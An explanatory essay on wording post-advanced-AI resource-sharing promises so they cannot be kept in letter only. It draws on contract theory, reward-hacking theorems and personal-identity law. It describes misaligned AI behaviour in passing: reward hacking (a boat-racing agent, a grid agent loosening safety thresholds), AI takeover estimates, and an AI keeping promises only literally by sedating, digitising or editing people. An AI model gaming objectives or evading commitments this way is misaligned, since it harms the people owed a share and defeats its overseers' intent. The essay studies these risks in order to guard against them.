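# Wording promises to share resources after advanced AI so that they cannot be kept in letter only

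## What a resource-sharing commitment is and how it can be kept in letter only

A resource-sharing commitment is a promise, made before anyone knows who will control advanced AI, that whoever ends up in control will give part of the resulting resources to everyone else. Advanced AI means systems that can do most of the work that now gives people, firms and states their income and power, so the party that controls them might come to own more than everyone else combined. That party is the promisor. The promisees are the people with a claim to a share, most of whom would have signed nothing.

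*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the most developed proposal for companies. AI firms would commit early to donating a large share of any profits they could earn only through transformative breakthroughs in AI. The rate would rise with a firm's profits, measured as a share of gross world product. A firm would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent and then 20 percent of profits in the next two brackets, and half of any profits above 10 percent of gross world product.

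Actual pledges are more modest. In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and Elon Musk promised a share of SpaceX to "every kid in America", according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). Google committed 1 percent of its profits and equity to philanthropy in 2005. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the AI companies have yet to decide how their plans would work, how transparent they would be and who would choose the beneficiaries.

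Gaps like these are ordinary in a first announcement, and lawyers can fill many of them. A harder problem is that a promisor far stronger than the promisees can choose the least demanding act that satisfies the finished text, and nobody is in a position to object. Whether any wording can prevent this is an open question, and it matters because there are fairly good reasons to make such promises early.

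### Why promise before anyone knows the winner

An early promise to share resources works as insurance, which is available only while the outcome is uncertain. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues this with a simple model. In it, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will be left with 1.

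Both powers are averse to risk. Their utility is logarithmic, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. On a base-ten scale, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as 100 units held for certain. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Since each would accept anything above 100, a deal needs only 200 of the 10,000 units to satisfy both, leaving a surplus of 9,800 for them to divide.

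The surplus from a deal shrinks as the odds move away from even. If one side's chance of winning is *p*, that side would accept 10^(4*p*) guaranteed units in place of the gamble, and its rival would accept 10^(4(1−*p*)). The surplus is the 10,000 units minus both amounts.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal (units) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98.0% |
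| 90% | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 879 | 8.8% |

An even split stays acceptable to both sides while the odds lie between about 8 and 92 percent. At 99 percent, the stronger side would demand at least 91 percent of everything. Waiting lowers the expected surplus even when neither side knows which way the odds will move. Today's estimate is the best guess of tomorrow's, and because the surplus curve bends downward, a move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move toward them would increase it. Forethought concludes that the parties must make such deals early or never. It rates deals between major powers as the most promising but least tractable kind, and it discusses safeguards such as ways to void or renegotiate a deal.

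Much of this depends on assuming that a party values resources logarithmically. A party that valued every unit equally would put the gamble at 5,000.5 units and would gain nothing from an even split. A misaligned AI, meaning one pursuing goals that its makers and other people did not want it to have, might value resources this way, since some such goals might simply call for as much matter and energy as possible. A bargain would still be possible between such a party and a cautious one with logarithmic values. On the same figures, the first needs 5,000.5 units and the cautious one needs 100, which leaves about 4,900 to divide, though the terms would favour the party with less fear of losing.

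The promise appeals to companies because its expected cost is low. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year under their scale. Discounted at 10 percent a year and adjusted for the 99 percent chance that the firm owes nothing, the promise has an expected cost of about $649 million today. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year. The expected cost rises once a firm can see a windfall coming, which is why *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the full report on the proposal, calls the project time-sensitive.

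### Who signs and who performs

The promisor could be a state, a company or an AI system, and in each case the party that signs may not be the party that later has to perform. A government can fall, or a private laboratory within its borders can develop advanced AI first. Companies can separate the two parties in more ways because they are easy to restructure. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues consider a signatory that books its windfall in a parent or subsidiary that never signed, and another that sells its AI assets to an unbound firm. They answer that the clause could bind the parent and count the profits of all subsidiaries, and that the sale price would itself count as profit, so selling at full value would save the shareholders nothing.

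Such commitments also face a selection effect that better drafting cannot fix. According to the same report, firms should be less willing to sign the more likely they are to earn a windfall, because managers owe duties to their shareholders. Firms that never have to pay would then be overrepresented among the signatories. One way around this is to collect from every potential winner in advance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated the idea that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity, as Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. The funds would then own part of whichever of those companies won, but they would own nothing in a newcomer, and their stake would be worth little if a company's owners lost control of its AI.

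The gap between making a promise and keeping it is even wider when an AI makes the promise. Suppose people can still shut a system down, but they let it grow because it promises them a fraction of whatever it later controls. They could have switched off the system that made the promise, but a successor far more capable than they are would have to keep it.

### The specimen commitment

A single sentence, which names no signatory and so covers all of these promisors, can serve as the specimen:

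> Whoever comes to control advanced AI shall devote one percent of its resources to the benefit of humanity.

In Forethought's model, a promise to share one percent makes the gamble about ten times as valuable to each side. If the winner hands over 100 of its 10,000 units, it keeps 9,900 and the loser has 101 instead of 1. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the gamble is then worth just under 1,000 guaranteed units to each side. Nearly all of this gain comes from the loser's better outcome, so the gain disappears if the 100 units are useless to the loser. The specimen does little to prevent that.

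A ruling group could keep the letter of the promise by spending the one percent on its own members, since they are part of humanity. An AI could keep every living person sedated in a storage facility and count the running costs as the benefit. It could transfer one percent of the matter it owns, but choose a cloud of cold gas that no human will ever reach. It could put the full amount in a trust that pays out in a billion years. Or it could alter people's desires so that a daily bowl of rice delighted them, and give them only that.

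Each of these acts arguably satisfies the sentence, and each exploits a different part of it. The first depends on who counts as humanity, and the second on what counts as a benefit. The gas cloud depends on how the promisor measures its resources, and the trust on when it must hand them over. In the rice example, the right people receive the goods on time and are content with them, but the problem is how they came to be content.

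### Broken, kept in letter, kept as meant

Suppose the promisor owes 100 units. If it hands over nothing, it breaks the promise. If it hands over 100 units that the promisees can live on and build with, it keeps the promise as meant. Literal fulfilment, which lies between the two, satisfies the words of a commitment while defeating the purpose both sides understood. The gas cloud is an example. Literal fulfilment has a practical advantage over a plain breach because the promisor can show that it delivered what the words required.

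There is no sharp line between keeping a commitment in letter only and breaching it. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues distinguish legal circumvention, through contractual loopholes or strategic accounting, from extralegal evasion, in which a firm intentionally flouts its obligations. They expect careful drafting to help with circumvention but think that the clause "probably cannot solve" evasion alone. But the 2020 report notes that moving profits between affiliates to escape the clause might violate the duty to perform contracts in good faith, in which case a court would treat it as a breach.

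A party can violate the spirit of a promise only if the promise had a purpose that both sides understood. Promising early helps establish such a purpose. While the outcome is open, each party may turn out to be the one that receives the share, so each has reason to want terms that would be worth something to the loser. Forethought compares this to the veil of ignorance, which John Harsanyi and John Rawls used to ask what arrangements people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Once one side has won, it no longer has an interest in that purpose, so the purpose has to be judged by what both sides understood when they signed. It is harder to say what the understanding was with the billions of people who signed nothing, and people who agree on the phrase "the benefit of humanity" may mean very different things by it.

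Even a party acting in good faith can keep a promise in letter only. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about equity. Forethought recounts that they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small circle of insiders came to own the assets. The distribution was equal, but if its purpose was broad ownership, it failed, and it would have failed even under a sincere government.

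Better wording helps only if the promisor cares at least about the wording, and that assumption is disputed. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep a promise to humans. Human promisors may not care about the wording either. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues note that a firm with a windfall would be among the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten the judges.

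The assumption could still hold in two ways. The promisor might have a motive to stay within the words, whether from conscience, reputation or training. Or the parties might build enforcement systems that bind the promisor. Forethought describes AI systems that would enforce a deal even against the side that built them, and a jointly built, AI-run force strong enough to deter defection. Such systems would make the drafting more important, because they may enforce the terms exactly as written, even if a gas cloud would satisfy them.

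### Testing a clause

A drafter can test any clause of such a promise by finding the act that satisfies it while giving up the least, rewording the clause so that this act no longer complies, and then checking what loopholes remain. The test shows how much of the outcome the wording secures and how much depends on goodwill, but it doesn't predict what the promisor will do.

Two pledges made in 2026 could be kept in letter only. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), Anthropic's fund would receive a further 2 percent of the company's shares for every 50 percent rise in value above a baseline still to be announced, but "at the board's discretion". Anthropic could comply with those words without transferring any more shares. Musk's promise was more specific: one SpaceX share for each of about 73 million children, worth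 nearly $11 billion in total at that day's closing price. But if SpaceX first split each share into a hundred, keeping the promise would cost about $110 million. Nothing suggests that either company plans to use these loopholes. The fund's legal terms may well be tighter than the announcement, and promising a fixed fraction of the company would prevent a split from reducing the value of Musk's gift.

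Repairing the specimen requires a few more terms. Its *resource base* is the total that the promised share is a fraction of, along with the unit used to measure that total. A *welfare floor* is a level of wellbeing that no promisee may fall below. A *reading rule* is a clause for interpreting the other clauses. Under a *judgment clause*, performance counts only if the promisees judge it adequate. Because the promisor might deceive or reshape the promisees, the clause may instead refer to their *idealised judgment*, which is what they would judge with more information, more reflection and no improper influence.

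The opening words of the specimen, "Whoever comes to control advanced AI", can be evaded most easily by arranging matters so that nobody fits the description. A company could spread its systems over forty affiliates, none of which controls anything that qualifies as advanced AI. The fix, modelled on one that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose for profits, is to bind any person, organisation or AI system that has such control, alone or jointly, together with its parents, subsidiaries and successors, and to count their holdings as one.

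That deals with the affiliates, but the word "control" is still a problem. Suppose every minister and chief executive follows the advice of an AI that holds no office and owns no shares. On paper the humans are in charge, so they owe the debt, and they may have little left to pay it with. A drafter could define control to include this kind of influence, but would then have to say how much influence is enough. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues respond to three ways a firm might evade their own clause, and concede that others probably remain.

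## Why whatever the wording leaves out tends to be sacrificed

The gap around the word "control" is an instance of what economists and lawyers call incomplete contracting. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise, and in practice nobody manages to write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. Read literally, this seemingly complete agreement requires delivery even if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, and payment even if the peas are rotten.

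### Why no contract covers everything

Drafters can't think of every situation, and working out terms for the ones they do think of takes time and money. Some matters are important to both sides but useless as contract terms, because no enforcer could observe or verify them. A party that notices a gap may strategically keep quiet, since asking for a clause would reveal what it knows. Parties also leave gaps deliberately when they expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or have a third party settle the matter.

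Firms that will still need each other in ten years can sensibly leave deliberate gaps in a contract and renegotiate later. With a sharing commitment, the renegotiation would happen after one side had won. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an initial contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over its replacement, and here those terms would be nearly all that those promised a share had to bargain with.

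Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly concerned with AI training, in which a reward function serves as the contract. A reward function is a formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification of rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

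They also describe why contracts between people usually work despite missing terms. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, but a person hired on the same terms will walk around it. Courts and custom supply the missing term, and she expects that breaking the vase would lose her money or reputation, or make her ashamed. A promisor with overwhelming power has little to fear from courts or lost business. A human ruling group might still feel shame, but a misaligned AI might not.

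More detailed clauses can even make matters worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Paying teachers by test scores gives them a reason to drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a sharing commitment that set a precise calorie ration and a stiff penalty for missing it could draw resources away from whatever the drafters found too hard to measure.

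### What happens to the items off the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry mathematically. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum level. People give a machine an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise its score. The paper proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum.

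The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the machine has finished maximizing its score and one unlisted attribute is still above its floor. The machine could lower that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. Its score would go up, so it had not finished. This happens even if the machine is indifferent to the unlisted attribute rather than hostile to it.

Unlike this machine, a promisor has projects of its own and may not want to maximise what the promisees get. But those projects compete for the same resources, so the promisor has a reason to divert anything the wording doesn't protect. The promisees would then get less of the listed items than in the model, because the promisor would supply no more than the required amount.

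The promisees do not necessarily lose much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Trade-offs between attributes must eventually turn bad, so that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The lowest possible level of an unlisted attribute must also be so low that life becomes terrible before the attribute reaches it.

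### Four goods and 100 units of effort

Suppose the promisor must spend 100 units of effort on the promisees, who value four things, but the commitment lists only food, housing and medicine. The total value to the promisees is the sum of the square roots of the effort spent on each item. The best division is 25 units each, which gives 4 × √25 = 20. A promisor following the list spends 33.3 units on each of the three listed items and nothing on the fourth, which gives 3 × √33.3, or about 17.3, a loss of 13 percent. The promisees could have made up for the omission by asking for 133 units instead of 100.

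Now suppose that the total value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. The best division is still 25 units each, worth about 12.9. But as any one amount approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the total. The table divides whatever the unlisted item does not get equally among the three listed ones.

| Units left for the unlisted item | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
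|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.0001 | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 17.3 | no lower bound |

In the logarithmic case, a larger share is a poor way to compensate for a shortage of the fourth item. With only 0.0001 units of it, the promisees would need about 4,700 units in total of the other three to be as well off as they were with 25 units of each item. If they had none of the fourth item, no amount of the other three would be enough.

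The danger therefore depends on whether the omitted item is essential. If it is music, the square roots are roughly right, because other things can make up for its loss. If it is breathable air, the logarithms are closer. Music also never quite falls to zero, because people can sing without the promisor's help, whereas a promisor with enough industry could use up or pollute all the air.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, which has the square-root form, is a system that recommends online content. It affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If none of them can fall below zero, a system that pursues only revenue and engagement achieves a total value of about 14.1 out of a possible 20. The designers in this example leave out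 diversity and community wellbeing because they are harder to measure than revenue. The drafters of a sharing commitment might also leave out essential things that they take for granted, and today they might well list income and medicine but not sunlight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the machine hold every unlisted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. They expect this to be hard, because the machine would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has named. The other is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals or switch the machine off. In their model, this reliably helps if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't hinder the revisions. A promisor who controls advanced AI could violate all three conditions.

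### When a partial list is safe

A well-chosen short list might still be good enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They compare a true goal with a proxy that an AI system pursues in its place. The two are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, or complete plans of behaviour, in opposite orders. Otherwise, raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score.

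Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A request to clean only the attic and bedroom is an unhackable proxy for what the owner wants. But if the owner asks only for the attic, the robot will choose cleaning it over cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would value those two more. As a rule of thumb, omissions are harmless if the omitted details together don't outweigh any single detail that remains.

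This test is hard for a promise to pass, because everything the drafters forgot must matter no more than the least important item they listed. Adding trivial items makes it harder, since the promisor could then favour a trivial item over an essential one that is missing.

More generally, suppose a system can vary its behaviour continuously in every direction, including by choosing actions at random with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the true goal does or be indifferent between all of them. If the system has only a finite set of policies, a useful partial proxy exists, except when the policies' expected frequencies for every action in every situation all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception to Skalse and colleagues' finite result, and derives their negative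 result as a special case of a broader theory.

This is a reason for drafters to give the promisor a short list of fully specified acts to choose from, rather than describe a good outcome and leave the means open. But even "Transfer this sum to these people by this date" can be carried out in countless ways, and the promisor chooses which.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no system would ever find that pair. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would give no credit for that. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising a reasonable proxy leaves people worse off than some reference policy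 would. It proves that the repaired proxies it studies cannot be hacked in this sense. A sharing commitment could meet such a standard and still disappoint, for instance if the reference were a world in which the people promised a share received nothing.

### Newer theorems on goodwill, information and pressure

The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives no weight to the unlisted attributes. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for an agent that partly shares the goals of the people it serves. Their parameter λ measures how far evaluation, rather than those shared goals, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent gives each unevaluated quality only (1 − λ) times its true weight. They prove that for any λ between 0 and 1, the agent puts too little effort into unevaluated qualities, at least when effort is equally productive everywhere.

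Even a little goodwill can make a big difference in the four-goods example. Suppose the promisor gives the unlisted item a tenth of its true weight and the listed items their full weight. In the square-root case, the unlisted item receives 0.3 units and the total is 17.9. In the logarithmic case, which falls outside Wang and Huang's assumptions but can be calculated the same way, it receives 3.2 units and the total falls modestly, from 12.9 to 11.6. With complete indifference to the unlisted item, the loss in that case had no limit. As an essential item runs short, each additional unit becomes so valuable that even a small weight is enough to keep the promisor from cutting it further.

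Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as an agent gains tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that grew from 55 checks to 550 would drop from full coverage to 11 percent. If the same holds for promises, a list that grows clause by clause will fall behind a promisor that keeps finding new ways to act. Wang and Huang concede that the count depends on how an analyst divides up quality. One broad clause might also cover many items at once. They reply that a single overall score gives the agent very little information. That reply is more convincing for a training signal than for a contract, since a willing reader can draw many requirements from one broad sentence.

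*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. It gives a lower bound on how many bits of information about people's real preferences the objective must contain to be safe. The bound is the product of two factors. The first reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The second is 1/*p*, where *p* is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. The second factor appears because a safe outcome might turn out to be unreachable, so the objective has to provide fallbacks.

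Suppose that pursuing an unrelated goal would score 0.01 on a scale up to 1, and that safety requires 0.5. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, about the size of a 50,000-word document. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective must be at least as long as a thousand such documents.

Patching the objective after each failure does not solve this, because there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that runs an electricity grid's software and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. A patch could rule that out and still leave many other dangerous shortcuts open.

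The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Someone who knows that starving the promisees is bad can infer that poisoning them is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the bound would remain very large, but a reader who could generalise from one cluster to the next would need much less information.

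They also prove that even a crude objective can do some good if the agent's capabilities are limited to the right degree. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has a related theorem. Under fairly general conditions, as pressure on a proxy increases, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. A promise's success while the promisor was weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would work later.

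### Contracts that do without a description

The economic theorists Maskin and Tirole (1999), however, argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that the parties need not lose anything by being unable to describe future events, as long as they can forecast their possible payoffs and how likely each one is. The contract can then set out a procedure instead of listing events. Once an event has occurred, the parties can describe it, and an enforcer runs the procedure, which gives them reason to report truthfully what is at stake.

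The rule that one person cuts a cake and another chooses a slice works on a similar principle, since it doesn't describe the cake. For the specimen promise, such a rule might require the promisor to divide everything it controls into a hundred lots and let the promisees pick one. The promisor could fill a lot with cold gas, but the promisees wouldn't have to choose it. If the values of the lots add up to the value of the whole, the best lot must be worth at least one percent of the whole by the promisees' own estimate.

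According to Maskin and Tirole, the theorem holds very generally if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and it survives renegotiation if they are risk-averse. A more technical condition is that when two events lead to the same payoffs, their relative likelihood must not reveal anything about earlier actions that no enforcer can verify. Maskin and Tirole believe that most models in the literature satisfy their assumptions, but they give examples in which the assumptions fail and the inability to describe events does matter.

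Economists disagree about how much this settles. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, stresses that the parties do no worse than if they could describe events in advance, which is still short of what a fully contingent contract might achieve. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds to the criticism with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Tirole (1999) discusses a tension in the standard approach between assuming that the parties are rational and assuming that transaction costs limit what they can put in a contract.

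Several of the theorem's conditions fail for a sharing commitment. Most seriously, the theorem needs an enforcer that can make the promisor accept the procedure's result. A party that controls advanced AI may be stronger than any court, so the enforcement systems that Forethought describes would have to be in place before it gains that control. A commitment not to renegotiate fails for the same reason, because the promisor could impose new terms whenever it liked. Risk aversion could replace that commitment. Most people are risk-averse, but an AI that values every unit of matter equally is not.

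The parties can meet the forecasting condition only in part. In Forethought's model, both powers know they will end up with either 10,000 units or 1. The promisees would also have to forecast how much they would gain or lose from acts that nobody has yet imagined. If the promisor might alter their desires, as in the rice example, the promisees would not know which desires to use in the forecast. The theorem also concerns parties who take part in the procedure, but most promisees would have signed nothing and might have no way to report anything.

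If the parties built a reliable enforcer in advance, they could rely less on lists and more on procedures, or on ownership, which determines who decides matters the contract doesn't cover. A few terms would still have to be explicit, because a procedure such as letting promisees choose among a hundred lots doesn't work if they are dead or sedated.

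## Who is owed the share, and what standard of life they are guaranteed

Two of the terms that a drafter would have to make explicit are who the promisees are and how well they must live. With both in place, the specimen commitment might read:

> Whoever comes to control advanced AI shall devote one percent of its resources to all human beings alive at signature, and their descendants, and shall secure for each of them a standard of living no lower than the median of the richest country at signature.

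A promise to individuals is harder to keep in letter only than a promise to humanity, because a few thousand survivors on an island would still be humanity. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, but the chance of human extinction would be only about 25 percent. If extinction means the death of everyone now alive, these figures imply that about a third of people would die on average in the takeovers that humanity survived. A promisor that owed the share to "humanity" could cause those deaths and still claim to have kept its promise by sharing with the survivors.

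### Stored and altered people

A promisor that owes something to each living person can save money by stretching the word "living". It could freeze or scan all 8 billion brains and keep them inactive in a vault, where they would need no food and could not complain. It might argue that nobody has died, because it could revive any of them. Or it could run the scans on a computer after altering them beyond recognition.

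Yudkowsky and Soares describe several such outcomes in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*. An AI that cared slightly about people might digitise their brains and leave them in a simulated environment, where whoever mastered it first could rule permanently. It might also keep humans but edit them to suit its own tastes, much as people who love nature might still edit out mosquitoes that kill children. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many ways there are to care about humans badly, but they do not expect an AI to go down this path at all.

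Whether a digitised person is still the promisee depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers disagree about. On biological views, a person is a living human organism, so a scan is only a record of someone who has died. On psychological views, which go back to John Locke, a person survives if someone later has the right mental links to them, such as memories, intentions and character traits. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 27 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation, and about 54 percent thought the person would die.

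Both views leave loopholes when used as contract terms. The promisor could satisfy a biological definition by keeping every body healthy, even if it rewrote every mind. A psychological definition would allow it to dispose of the bodies, and might also allow it to rewrite the minds gradually.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes direct psychological connections, such as remembering yesterday's lunch, from continuity, which is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Suppose a share is promised to whoever is psychologically continuous with a person alive today, and the promisor removes one percent of that person's remaining memories, aims and traits every night. The person stays strongly connected from each day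 to the next, so the chain never breaks and the promise is kept in letter. After a year, only about 2.6 percent (0.99 to the power of 365) of the original memories, aims and traits are left.

A drafter could instead require strong connections to the person who was alive at signature. That would stop the nightly edits, but a baby alive at signature would lose her claim by growing up. An adult who went through a religious conversion or lived for a very long time might lose theirs too.

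Parfit thought that in some intermediate cases there is no fact about whether the original person has survived. A promisor could stop editing a person wherever the answer became unclear, so the drafter has to stipulate one. For instance, the commitment could count people as dead if the promisor keeps them inactive for more than thirty days, except during medical treatment. It could also count being moved to a computer as death unless the person chose it.

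These stipulations have drawbacks too. Freezing someone might be the only way to save them from an incurable disease, and a promisor that would get no credit for it might let them die. The exception for people who choose to be digitised depends on how the promisor obtained their consent.

Forethought suggests that two parties could bet on whether identity survives certain kinds of uploading and agree to let a particular AI model decide the matter later, or cancel the bet if it can't. The parties to a sharing commitment could leave the definition of survival to a similar arbiter, but the promisor would have to remain bound if the arbiter couldn't decide, because otherwise the promisor would profit from the uncertainty. Until the arbiter reached a decision, the commitment would have to count digitised people as dead.

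### How added people dilute the share

The words "and their descendants" create the opposite problem, because the promisor can gain by adding promisees. Suppose it must divide the one percent equally among them, and it creates 8 trillion minimal beings that arguably qualify, perhaps by growing them from donated cells. The number of promisees rises from 8 billion to 8.008 trillion, so each share falls about a thousandfold. The original 8 billion people together are left with 0.1 percent of the fund, which is 0.001 percent of the promisor's resources.

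This saves the promisor nothing if the newcomers use the other 99.9 percent for themselves. To gain the most from the trick, the promisor would have to design newcomers who need very little and want to spend the rest on whatever it was going to do anyway.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Otto, et al v. Gore, et al* (2012) describes an American case of the same manoeuvre, with a single recruit. Bill and Vieve Gore, whose company makes Gore-Tex fabric, had set up a trust for their grandchildren. Its formula allowed for the stock that each grandchild could expect to inherit from their parents. Four of the Gores' five children had four children each, and those sixteen grandchildren were due to receive 420 shares apiece. The fifth, Susan Gore, had three sons, who were due to receive 95 each. In 2003 she adopted her 65-year-old ex-husband. Counting him as a grandchild would have raised her branch's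 total from 285 shares to 1,400 and reduced the amount for each grandchild in the other branches from 420 to 350.

He had agreed to pass any money on to the three sons. Within days of the adoption he was thinking about keeping it, and by the end of 2004 he had decided to keep all the income. A promisor that created new promisees to recover its own money could find that they kept it too, so it would want to create them loyal.

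The court ruled that the ex-husband was not a grandchild under the trust. Two details of the case should worry a drafter. The Gores had told their lawyer that the group of grandchildren should close at the later of two dates, one of which was the death of the surviving grandparent. Vieve Gore lived until 2005, so that rule would not have kept the ex-husband out. And the court could consider what the Gores had wanted only because it found the word "grandchild" ambiguous. If the trust had plainly included people adopted at any age and for any reason, that wording might have helped Susan's side.

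A promised share can be diluted even when everyone acts in good faith. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider conscious software that can copy itself as fast as someone can supply hardware. If every such mind had the same claim to a basic income as a human, an equal stipend would fall below what a human needs to survive. Humans would fare no better if the money were divided according to how much each recipient would benefit. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, using it for them would support 120 times as much life.

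*Superintelligence 17*, which summarises part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that if each new being draws resources from a common pool, the population will grow until resources run short, because the beings that reproduce most come to make up most of the population. Its remedy is for parents to provide for their offspring out of their own resources.

Property law already has a version of this remedy, called division by family line, or *per stirpes*. Each person alive when the promise was signed would hold one equal share, which their children would inherit and divide among themselves. If one promisee had a thousand descendants, each would have a thousandth of a share, and nobody else's portion would change. The 8 trillion newcomers would get nothing unless they belonged to one of these family lines. When a line died out, its share would have to go to the other lines, because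 a promisor that got it back would gain from people having no children.

If shares are divided by family line, the size of each descendant's share depends on how many siblings and cousins they have. Shulman and Bostrom discuss measures that could limit this, such as requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or rationing permits to reproduce. Both restrict the freedom to have children, but they argue that human societies would probably accept such limits if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine.

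### Borrowing the "lives in being" rule

The family-line rule depends on a fixed starting list of people, and English property law has a precedent for that as well. To stop the dead from controlling property forever, the traditional rule against perpetuities required a future interest in property to take effect, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone already alive when the document took effect. These people, called "lives in being", did not have to be beneficiaries, so drafters often named all the living descendants of a monarch, a group that was easy to trace and that nobody could add to afterwards.

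A sharing commitment could limit its beneficiaries to people alive on the day it is signed. A register could serve as evidence that someone was alive that day, but a missing entry should not cancel a claim, because hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity.

Drafters should be more hesitant to copy the property rule's use of deaths to measure time. The merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left instructions for the income from his fortune to accumulate until the last of his descendants then living had died, and the dispute over who should inherit was still in court in 1856. If a sharing commitment released its funds only after the last named person died, the promisor could keep the funds by keeping one person's brain frozen. If the promisor's duties ended at that last death, it would gain by hastening the deaths. English law now uses a fixed period of 125 years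 for most new trusts instead. A fixed date is also safer for a sharing commitment, because nobody has to decide whether a frozen person is alive.

Even so, a closed list leaves people out. Children born later have claims only through their ancestors, and digital minds with no human ancestor have none. Shulman and Bostrom warn that past societies have used similar exclusions to justify oppression. They cite the principle that two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of.

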